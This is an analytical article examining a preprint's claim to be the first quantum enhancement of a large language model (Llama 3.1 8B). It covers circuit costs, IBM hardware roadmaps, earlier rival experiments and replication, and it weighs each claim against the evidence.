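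The team hopes to reach three or four qubits this way on near-term processors, and five or six as gates improve. It gives no example of a block compiled like this, so nobody can yet say how short the circuits would be or how much of the improvement in perplexity would remain.

Exact circuits with fewer CZ gates may also be possible. In a circuit made of CZ gates and real rotations, each CZ gate adds at most two independent angles. Three qubits start with one angle each, and an 8 by 8 rotation has 28 parameters, so a circuit that can produce every such rotation needs at least 13 CZ gates. The team's circuits have 45, although that count seems to include the gates that load the slice.

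To find out whether short circuits could be good enough, the team analysed the entanglement in SmolLM2's trained full-width matrices, which correspond to nine or ten qubits. The team divided the qubits into two groups. A matrix that acts on each group separately is a single product of two smaller matrices, and its circuit needs no gates between the groups. Any other matrix is a weighted sum of several such products. The entropy of the weights is low if one term dominates and high if many terms have similar weights.

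The trained matrices' entropy averaged only 4.7 to 7.8% of the team's value for random matrices, but the matrices still weren't simple. Depending on matrix size, an average of 84 to 201 terms had weights above 1% of the largest weight. The team concludes that approximate compilation is the natural next step.

Low entropy is weak evidence that a short circuit would preserve the gain. An entropy this low means that one term has most of the weight, and in a matrix initialized as the identity, that term may be little more than the identity. In the Llama adapter, for example, the identity component has a weight of 0.953, so a circuit that does nothing closely resembles the adapter but does not improve perplexity. A useful approximation has to capture the small remainder, which in the SmolLM2 matrices is spread over many terms.

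Low entanglement also makes a matrix easier to handle on an ordinary computer. Tensor networks, the basis of the company's compression software, work best on matrices with few important terms. If the trained matrices suit short quantum circuits, they may well suit tensor networks too.

### IBM's plans for better hardware

IBM's newest processors are faster and can run larger circuits, but their gates are about as accurate as those in the San Sebastián machine. According to an IBM blog post, Nighthawk r2, introduced in September 2026, has 120 qubits and runs up to 100,000 shots per second, compared with about 4,000 on the Heron processors. It is faster because it resets the qubits more quickly between shots. At 100,000 shots per second, the 131,072 shots that the Llama adapter needs for one token would take 1.3 seconds instead of 33, not counting compilation and data transfer.

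Nighthawk r2 also gives accurate results for circuits with more than 7,500 gates. A three-qubit adapter fails with 45 CZ gates, but its task is different. IBM's figure is for estimating observables, which are averages over many shots. Some errors don't affect a given average, and software can partly correct for others. The adapter needs the size of every entry in a slice, and it passes any errors on to the rest of the model. If all 7,500 were CZ gates with the San Sebastián chip's error rate, only about one shot in 600,000 would contain no gate error.

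IBM (2026) announced in November that the next version, Nighthawk r3, will run 10,000 operations on 520 qubits, and that it plans to link two of these chips in 2027. Neither system will have full error correction.

Error correction spreads the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones, so the machine can detect and repair errors during the computation. A computer that can do this reliably enough for long calculations is called fault-tolerant. IBM expects to deliver its first, Starling, in 2029. In August, IBM (2026) connected two cooling modules as a step towards Starling. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is examining whether anyone can build an industrially useful fault-tolerant computer by 2033. In October, IBM (2026) reported that DARPA had selected it for the stage in which independent experts test the hardware.

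Starling is designed to have about 200 logical qubits and run 100 million operations, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. An exactly compiled eight-qubit block has about 400,000 gates, so it should fit. A general 12-qubit matrix, which would cover Llama's whole activation vector, probably wouldn't fit. If the number of gates keeps quadrupling with each added qubit, a single shot would need about 100 million gates, the machine's entire capacity. The real number would be higher, because error-corrected computers have to build most rotations out of many simpler gates.

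### The scaling argument

The preprint's case for quantum hardware therefore depends on circuits much shorter than exact ones. The team considers a "brickwork" circuit, in which gates connect neighbouring pairs of qubits and the pairing alternates from layer to layer, like bricks in a wall. With ten qubits and 200 layers, it has about 2,000 adjustable angles. A general rotation matrix for the 1,024 amplitudes it acts on has 1,024 × 1,023/2 parameters, or about 524,000. The number of angles grows in proportion to the number of qubits, while the general matrix's parameter count roughly quadruples with each added qubit. The team calls the circuit a "compressed parameterisation" of the matrix and considers this difference the central case for quantum hardware.

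The arithmetic is correct, but an ordinary computer can store the same 2,000 angles. It can apply the gates one by one, updating the list of amplitudes each time, without writing out the large matrix. For Llama, the circuit needs 12 qubits, so the list has 2¹², or 4,096, amplitudes. That is the same length as the activation vector, which the computer already has in memory.

The calculation is also quick. Rotating one qubit takes two multiplications per amplitude, and a CZ gate only changes signs. A 12-qubit circuit with 200 layers and one angle per qubit in each layer has 2,400 angles and takes about 20 million multiplications. Multiplying by a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 17 million, so the circuit saves memory but no arithmetic. Both are tiny compared with the roughly 8 billion multiplications the rest of Llama needs for each token.

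The comparison between 2,000 and 524,000 parameters also involves two different sets of matrices. The team writes that the circuit explores the same space as the general parameterisation, but a circuit this short, with only 2,000 angles, can produce just a small part of the possible rotations of 1,024 numbers. Every compression method has this limitation, and it does no harm if the circuit can produce the useful matrices, but experiments are needed to find out whether it can.

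The team hasn't run that experiment. Its evidence that larger blocks help comes from general matrices with all their parameters, up to 39.8 million for SmolLM2. A fair test of the scaling argument, which wouldn't need a quantum computer, would be to train brickwork circuits of different depths in place of those matrices and measure how much of the improvement remains.

The team also expects the advantage to be more pronounced in models of Llama's size. Its Llama results suggest how much a larger circuit could add there. The orthogonal matrix for all 4,096 entries, trained with the sign rule, reached a perplexity of 8.618, compared with 8.752 for the 4 by 4 blocks. This adapter could have learned the matrix of any 12-qubit circuit of real gates, apart from a possible change of sign, which the measurement removes. A perfect quantum computer would therefore be unlikely to get much below 8.618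 at this site, a further improvement of 1.5% over the 4 by 4 blocks.

### Circuit-shaped adapters on ordinary computers

Other researchers already use the structure of quantum circuits to save parameters without a quantum computer. In *QuanTA*, Chen, Dangovski and colleagues (2024) treat an activation vector like the state of a few quantum particles. A vector of 4,096 entries, for example, becomes a four-dimensional grid of 16 × 8 × 8 × 4. Each trained "gate" is a small matrix that mixes the entries along two of the four dimensions. Applying one gate for each pair of dimensions lets every entry influence every other.

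For this grid, the six gates have 43,008 parameters, compared with 16.8 million for a full matrix. The method adds the result to the output of the frozen weight matrix. It also subtracts a frozen copy of the gates' initial values so that the adapted model starts identical to the original. After training, the gates multiply out to an ordinary matrix that can be merged into the weights, so using the adapted model takes no extra computation.

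Chen and colleagues tested QuanTA on Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the model in the quantum experiment. They trained 0.035% as many parameters as the model has and averaged 85.8% on eight tests of everyday reasoning. LoRA, with twenty times as many trained parameters, averaged 80.8% in published results, and a stronger variant called DoRA reached 85.2%. On DROP, a test that requires reasoning about numbers in a passage, Llama 2 7B scored 59.5 with QuanTA and 59.4 when the researchers retrained all its weights. The models were trained for the particular kind of task, so these scores are weak evidence about perplexity on Wikipedia, but they show that circuit-shaped adapters can work well in models of this size.

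QuanTA's gates don't have to be unitary. The researchers dropped that condition because ordinary computers don't require it, so each gate is less constrained than it could be on a quantum processor. The signs are also correct without a special rule.

*Quantum-PEFT* (Koike-Akino, Tonin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the unitary condition and builds its adapters from a standard family of quantum gates. The number of trained parameters grows with the logarithm of the vector's length, so doubling the length adds a roughly constant number of parameters, whereas in LoRA it doubles them. The paper reports competitive results on several language and image tasks with far fewer parameters than the smallest possible LoRA. The Llama team presents the same kind of reduction in parameters as the case for quantum hardware.

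### Loading and reading out a full vector

A quantum processor also has to load the activation vector into the qubits and recover the result by measurement, two steps that an ordinary computer avoids.

A circuit that loads 4,096 arbitrary entries needs thousands of gates. At the San Sebastián chip's error rate, a circuit with about 4,000 CZ gates would load them without a CZ error in only about one shot in 1,200.

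Reading out takes many more shots for a larger block. The amplitudes become smaller as their number grows, while the shot noise in each one stays about the same. For a vector with d entries and N shots, the total error relative to the vector's length is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{4N}}$$

With four entries and 8,192 shots, this error is about 1%. Getting the same accuracy for 4,096 entries would take about 11 million shots. Even if the circuit itself took no time, these would take around 47 minutes on a Heron processor and just under two minutes on Nighthawk r2. Running several copies in parallel would shorten the time but not reduce the total work. Loading and applying the circuit 11 million times would take about 70 billion gates per token, to replace 20 million multiplications.

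The sign rule also does more harm in larger blocks, as the SmolLM2 results showed. The November design avoids much of this by loading the entries as gate angles and reading out averages, but it relies on small circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate easily.

### Training circuits that nobody can simulate

Larger circuits are also harder to train. In many types of circuit, the gradient that guides training shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, and it shrinks further as a deep circuit becomes more like a random one. Researchers call this a barren plateau, because the loss looks flat in every direction.

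If the variance of the gradient halves with each additional qubit, a typical gradient at 50 qubits would be about 0.00000003. Shot noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of shots, so detecting a gradient this small would require around 10¹⁵ shots, which would take more than 300 years on Nighthawk r2. Some real circuits have much larger gradients.

Small, shallow or separate circuits avoid the problem, but ordinary computers tend to be able to simulate them. Amoussou and colleagues write that the restrictions that keep circuits trainable "may also preserve classical simulability", and that it is unclear whether a useful range exists between circuits that can be simulated and circuits that can't be trained. Ordinary computers can simulate their own design.

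The method used with Llama trains the circuit on ordinary computers, which works only if they can calculate what the circuit does. Once a circuit is too large for that, the team would have to train it on the quantum processor itself or find a way to train it without calculating its full output. The preprint doesn't address this.

### When the claim could hold

The team responds to the objection that its circuits are easy to simulate by saying that its scaling argument concerns what happens as matrices become very large, "not the present 4 × 4 regime". It also concedes in the preprint that classical computers can apply any such matrix, and presents the advantage as a more compact way to describe the matrix.

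This addresses a complaint about the size of the present circuits, but not the objection that ordinary computers can use the compact description too. The team is comparing brickwork circuits with Cayley matrices, and both kinds of computer can use either one. Quantum hardware gains an advantage only when an ordinary computer can no longer calculate what the compact circuit does. Deep circuits with a lot of entanglement become impractical to simulate exactly at around 50 qubits, where storing the amplitudes would take about 9 million gigabytes.

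Making the language model bigger wouldn't make the circuit too large for ordinary hardware, because with amplitude encoding, doubling the length of the activation vector adds just one qubit. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as the 8B model, but its vectors have 16,384 entries, which fit in 14 qubits. A 50-qubit adapter would need a vector of about 10¹⁵ entries. More generally, if ordinary hardware can store the circuit's input vector, it can also store the circuit's amplitudes.

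A different design could avoid this limit. One 128-qubit circuit could take all 4,096 of Llama's entries as gate angles, two per qubit in each of 16 rounds. If each round linked the qubits in a chain, as in the November design, the circuit would have about 2,000 two-qubit gates, well within what IBM plans for Nighthawk r3. It could be hard to simulate, because each round can at most double the number of terms that a tensor network has to keep at any point in the chain, so 16 rounds could require up to 65,536 terms. Eight rounds, enough for the 2,048 entries of Qwen3-30B, would need at most 256, which an ordinary computer can manage.

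Quantum hardware may therefore be able to run a circuit that can't be simulated exactly before anyone knows how to train one for a language model. The November experiments also give little reason to expect better predictions from such a circuit, since switching off the entanglement didn't make the model worse.

The preprint compares the Llama run with a 2001 experiment in which a quantum computer factored 15. The arithmetic was trivial, but the experiment showed that Shor's factoring algorithm could run on a physical machine. The comparison fits the hardware demonstration better than the scaling argument, because Shor had already shown that his algorithm would factor large numbers far faster than any known classical method. No comparable analysis exists for quantum adapters, so a larger version might have no advantage.

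The kind of data may matter more than the size of the model. In July, IBM and the software company Algorithmiq published a quantum advantage experiment that simulated a quantum material. IBM estimates that the leading tensor-network methods would need 240 times more memory to match the accuracy of a newer version of the experiment than they needed for the original. A model that predicts how such materials behave could use results that only a quantum processor can supply. Nobody has identified a pattern in Wikipedia articles that a large quantum circuit could capture and an ordinary network couldn't.

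## The claim to be the first "quantum enhancement"

Aizpurua and colleagues describe the Llama run as, "to our knowledge, the first demonstration of end-to-end quantum enhancement" of a large language model. They add four more conditions, each of which excludes some earlier work. The model is production-scale and widely deployed, the hardware is superconducting, and the task is autoregressive generation (writing text one token at a time).

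### What each qualifier excludes

"To our knowledge" limits the claim to what the team found in the literature, and the preprint's reference list suggests a hurried search. The list gives the wrong authors for the two closest papers on quantum finetuning, which came from the companies Origin Quantum and IonQ. It also leaves out two experiments on language generation from late 2025.

The team uses "end-to-end" in a limited sense that excludes experiments in which a quantum processor handled only a few sample tokens. Balauca and colleagues also trained their models on quantum processors, and by that broader standard the Llama run isn't end-to-end.

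"Production-scale" has no stated threshold, but it excludes models with up to about 150 million parameters, including the team's own SmolLM2, which generated text with a quantum adapter in early 2025 if the preprint's dates are right.

"Widely deployed" excludes models built only for an experiment. A model's popularity doesn't affect the physics, since the same circuits would run equally well in an obscure model.

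"Superconducting" excludes machines that use trapped ions or photons as qubits. The claim doesn't seem to need this condition, since the team replaces it with the broader "gate-based" in the preprint's introduction. That term covers those machines and excludes only other designs, such as quantum annealers, which are built for optimisation problems.

"Autoregressive generation" excludes classifiers, including a text classifier on a 72-qubit processor that the team cites. It also excludes diffusion language models, which can fill in missing words in any order. *Circuit Hypernetworks for Quantum-Augmented Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a test of such a model on superconducting hardware, but the paper dates from September, four months after the Llama preprint.

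The publicity dropped some of these limits. Multiverse Computing opens its post with "For the first time" and omits "to our knowledge". Live Science reports a first "quantum enhancement" of a production-scale, pretrained model and omits the condition about generating text.

### Origin Quantum's 7-billion-parameter models

The most serious rival is an experiment by Origin Quantum, a company in Hefei, China, that built the 72-qubit superconducting computer Origin Wukong. The paper on it, *Quantum-Enhanced LLM Efficient Fine Tuning* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2025), claims the "First Implementation of Quantum Computing Inference on Real Machines". It first appeared in March 2025, 14 months before the Llama preprint. The team adapted two public models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

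Their adapter is a modified LoRA. It replaces LoRA's two thin matrices with tensor networks and puts a small quantum circuit between them. In the design that the paper illustrates, the computation has five steps:

1. A tensor network reduces the activation vector to 128 numbers, and a small classical layer reduces these to four.
2. Each of the four numbers sets the angle of a gate on its own qubit. Gates with trained angles then link the qubits.
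3. Measurement gives one average per qubit, between −1 and 1.
4. The software multiplies each of the four numbers by its qubit's average and adds the original number to the result.
5. Another classical layer and a second tensor network expand the four results into a correction to the frozen layer's output.

Step 4 amounts to

$$z_i' = z_i\,(1 + q_i)$$

where z_i is one of the four numbers and q_i is the average for its qubit. The circuit therefore scales each number by a factor between 0 and 2. If it always returned zero, a working classical adapter would remain.

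Kong and colleagues trained the adapter with simulated, noise-free circuits. A version of the paper from April 2025 also reports results with the circuits running on Wukong:

| Adapter | Trained parameters | Perplexity, counselling | BLEU-4, counselling | Perplexity, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1.26 million | 5.5785 | 14.8 | 2.5235 |
| QuanTA | 0.73 million | 5.0758 | 13.4 | 2.4675 |
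| Quantum hybrid, simulated | 0.30 million | 4.8350 | 16.0 | 2.3556 |
| Quantum hybrid on Wukong | 0.30 million | 4.8325 | 18.1 | 2.3550 |

The counselling data consists of Chinese conversations between counsellors and clients. BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences in a model's answer also occur in a reference answer, and a higher score is better. The score requires answers written by the model, so this was a test of generation, not classification.

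The experiment appears to meet nearly all of Multiverse Computing's conditions. The models are pretrained, public and almost as large as Llama 3.1 8B, the processor is superconducting, and the task includes writing text. Perplexity on the counselling data was 13% lower than with LoRA. The experiment also compares its results with those of LoRA and QuanTA, a control that the Llama experiment lacks.

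### What ran on Wukong

The state newspaper Global Times announced the work on 7 April 2025 under the headline *China's homegrown superconducting quantum computer completes world's first fine-tuning*. Finetuning is a form of training, however, and the paper describes training in simulation. In *First encounter*, an article for the South China Morning Post, Ling quotes Chen Zhaoyun, one of the paper's authors, who also claims that the finetuning ran on a real quantum computer. The article also says that the model made 15% fewer mistakes on the counselling data, but the 15% in the paper is a reduction in training loss, which isn't a count of mistakes.

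The paper reports inference on the chip but doesn't make clear how much of that inference the chip performed. Kong and colleagues give the number of circuits per batch as the batch size multiplied by the number of qubits. The formula doesn't include the length of the text, although calculating perplexity requires the circuit's output at every token. The batch size may count tokens instead of conversations. Global Times reported that one batch can produce hundreds of quantum tasks, which would mean at least 50 items per batch with four qubits.

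Computing every token would have been a big job. One of the paper's test sets has 50 conversations, and the length limit was 1,024 tokens. At four circuits per token, that is up to about 205,000 circuits for a single adapter, and LoRA usually modifies many layers. Wukong had completed about 350,000 tasks for all its users in the previous 15 months, according to Global Times. One task may contain many circuits, so the job could have been feasible, but the paper should describe a run of this size in more detail. It gives only a general description of how the software submits circuits and collects results.

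The hybrid also did surprisingly well on Wukong, at least matching the noise-free simulation on every measure in the paper's two tables of test results. In the hardware experiments by IonQ and by Balauca and colleagues, noise made results worse. The differences in perplexity are at most 0.05% and could be due to chance. The rise in BLEU-4 from 16.0 to 18.1 is much larger, but two versions with practically the same perplexity should write answers of about the same quality, so random variation in a small set of answers is a more likely explanation than a benefit from the hardware. Accuracy on the mathematics test rose from 93% to 100%. All the percentages reported for that test fit a set of 30 questions, so the rise would be two answers.

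Nor do the tables include a version of the adapter without the circuit. The hybrid may have beaten LoRA because of its tensor networks.

These are reasons to doubt how much the quantum circuit did, but they don't justify how Aizpurua and colleagues treat the paper. They mention it in half a sentence as a proposed method for finetuning, then write that earlier approaches are "limited to simulators, focus on classification rather than autoregressive generation", or work at a "restricted linguistic scale". Kong and colleagues reported hardware results and tested generation, so only the last description could apply, and only because their test sets were small and specialised.

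The team may have read an early version of the paper by Kong and colleagues. The method is called QWTHN in the abstract and QTHA in the hardware tables, so Kong and colleagues probably added those tables in a revision. But they already listed inference on a real machine as their first contribution. A fair summary would have mentioned this and explained why the Llama run differs. In November, Amoussou and colleagues again listed the paper only as work on "fine-tuning".

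### Smaller models and simulated circuits

The other earlier experiments are easier to distinguish from the Llama run:

| Experiment | Size of the language model | Task | Use of a quantum processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin Quantum, March 2025 | about 7 billion parameters | Generation | Inference, extent unclear |
| IonQ, April 2025 | about 110 million | Classification | None |
| HyQuT, November 2025 | 8 million and 150 million | Generation | None reported |
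| Balauca and colleagues, December 2025 | Very small, 24-word vocabulary | Next-word prediction | Training and evaluation |
| Multiverse Computing, May 2026 | 8 billion | Generation | One adapter, every token |

*Quantum Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Kim, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes IonQ's classifier. An existing model turns a film review into a vector, and a quantum circuit helps decide whether the review is positive or negative. The researchers reported that the classifier was up to 3.14% more accurate than classical versions of similar size. They simulated all the circuits, including the effects of noise. IonQ's later study with its own quantum computer, described above, used the same kind of task, so neither study is an earlier example of what was done in the Llama run.

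HyQuT is a language model with simulated quantum circuits built into it from the start. *Hybrid Quantum Transformer for Language Generation* (Kong, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first hybrid quantum-classical large language model for generating text. The researchers trained it on eight graphics processors. The larger version has 133 million parameters, compared with 149 million for its classical counterpart, and the researchers say ten qubits and about 80 gates replace the missing parameters, about 16 million.

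Most of that saving comes from ordinary compression. The smaller version of HyQuT replaces a matrix of 524,288 weights with a classical layer that reduces 512 numbers to 20, a quantum circuit with 40 trained parameters, and another classical layer that expands the circuit's output. Together these have about 12,300 parameters, and a classical component with an equally narrow middle would save about as many. HyQuT's researchers judged the quality of its writing from sample answers, which are coherent but repetitive.

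Balauca and colleagues have the best claim to be first at the broader task of language modelling on quantum hardware. On their artificial sentences, random guessing gives a perplexity of 24. Their recurrent quantum model, which reads a sentence one word at a time, scored 3.47 in simulation, the same as a small classical transformer. It scored 3.86 when they ran the trained circuits on an IBM processor, and 4.82 when they also trained it on a quantum processor. The Llama team has no perplexities measured on quantum hardware. However, Balauca and colleagues trained their model on only 200 sentences, and its results are weak evidence about models of practical size.

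Many experiments can be called the first of their kind if enough conditions are attached. *Trainable Quantum-Native Language Models* (October 2026) claims to present the first recurrent language model that takes its probabilities directly from measurements on the quantum chip, with no classical layer to convert them. The model produces each character as eight bits and runs a new circuit for each bit. The paper describes the output as "letter-shaped and weak".

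### Which version of the claim holds

A narrow version of the claim probably holds. The Llama run is the first clearly documented case of a quantum processor computing a trained component for every token while a pretrained model with billions of parameters wrote an answer. Aizpurua and colleagues report the number of circuits, gates per circuit, shots and running time, and these figures are consistent with one another. If Origin Quantum released records showing that Wukong had done the same for its models, even this narrow version would be false.

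Kong and colleagues reported using circuits on quantum hardware to improve a language model of this size more than a year before the Llama result, so the broad claim to be first doesn't hold. The circuit's contribution to their result is unproven, but rejecting it for that reason would mean rejecting the Llama result too, since the gain there doesn't depend on quantum hardware.

The hardware results also support the word "enhancement" less than the claim implies, because the two featured answers are the only improvements to Llama that the team confirmed on the quantum processor.

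Amoussou and colleagues claim, more precisely, that the company's November experiment was the first "replacement of transformer-block function by a quantum module" in a model of that size. They add that the experiment gives the language model no new capability.

### Enhancement and advantage

The team claims "enhancement" rather than "advantage" because the two terms have different requirements. Enhancement only requires the model to perform better with the adapter than without it, regardless of what kind of computer runs the adapter. Advantage requires beating the best classical method, which is impossible here because classical computers can easily simulate these circuits.

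The preprint isn't entirely consistent about this. Aizpurua and colleagues also write that the "expressivity advantage is real and growing". Their evidence, obtained on ordinary computers, is that larger blocks lower SmolLM2's perplexity, which shows an advantage of large matrices over small ones.

The July announcement by IBM (2026) and Algorithmiq shows what a claim of quantum advantage involves. The companies simulated how information moves through an irregular material, and they say quantum computers can now beat leading classical methods on efficiency, cost or accuracy. They had published the problem and their results eight months earlier on a public tracker, where anyone could try to match them. According to IBM, no classical method has been reliable across the full range of the problem, and the methods researchers tried gave conflicting results.

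The companies had no exact answer to check the quantum result against, so they tested it by changing the noise, adjusting the gates and repeating the calculation on several processors. The results stayed stable. Algorithmiq also released some of the classical software it uses to challenge such claims. The conclusion is still provisional, because stable results can all contain the same error and someone may find a better classical method. IBM also has a commercial interest in the outcome.

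The material simulation ran on a Heron processor, the same family of chip that computed the Llama adapter, so the difference between the two claims comes from the circuits, not the hardware. Any laptop could immediately meet a similar public challenge for the adapter.

### The comparison with factoring 15

Aizpurua and colleagues compare their experiment with one from 2001, in which Lieven Vandersypen and colleagues ran Shor's algorithm by controlling the spins of atomic nuclei with nuclear magnetic resonance. The 2001 experiment settled whether the algorithm could run on a physical device, and the Llama team writes that "the analogous question for quantum AI is now answered".

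Factoring 15 on a quantum computer mattered because researchers knew what a larger one could do with the same algorithm, which Peter Shor had worked out in 1994. The number of steps in the algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the number of digits, so doubling the digits multiplies the work by about eight. By the usual estimate, going from 300 to 600 digits multiplies the work of the best known classical method by roughly a billion, though nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible.

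No comparable result supports the quantum adapter. Using more blocks of the same size would increase the work proportionally on both quantum and classical computers, so the quantum processor would never catch up. Larger blocks would face the problems with gates, loading and training described earlier.

The analogy is also weak on the hardware side. Controlling several qubits for a whole algorithm was a difficult experiment in 2001, whereas two-qubit circuits with 24 gates were routine by 2026. The Llama team's practical achievement was to connect a language model to a quantum processor and pass about 85,000 small calculations between them without breaking the model's output.

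Multiverse Computing writes that this removes "the most basic doubt", whether quantum computers and language models could work together. There was little reason for that doubt, since a language model can use any vector of the right length, including one computed by a quantum computer. It was less clear whether the values would be accurate enough, and they were for one adapter with two-qubit circuits.

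### Code and replication

The evidence comes from a preprint whose five authors all list Multiverse Computing as an affiliation. They declare no competing interests, although the company uses the result in its publicity. They offer the code "upon reasonable request". Balauca and colleagues, by contrast, published their code, and *Trainable Quantum-Native Language Models* describes a script that saves the job identifiers, raw counts and measured probabilities from its hardware runs.

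Aizpurua and colleagues call the improvement "reproducible", but no independent group appears to have published a replication as of early December 2026. The November experiment is not an independent replication, because it used a different model and a different quantum component, and three of the same researchers took part.

If the team released the trained adapter, anyone able to run Llama 3.1 8B could check the main number by measuring perplexity on WikiText, and could repeat the benchmarks, without a quantum computer. The adapter's 6,144 parameters, stored in 64-bit precision, would fit in a file of about 49 kilobytes. The raw counts from the San Sebastián machine would let others check the hardware run as well. Without the adapter file, another group would have to train its own and guess at details missing from the preprint, such as which model served as Llama's teacher.
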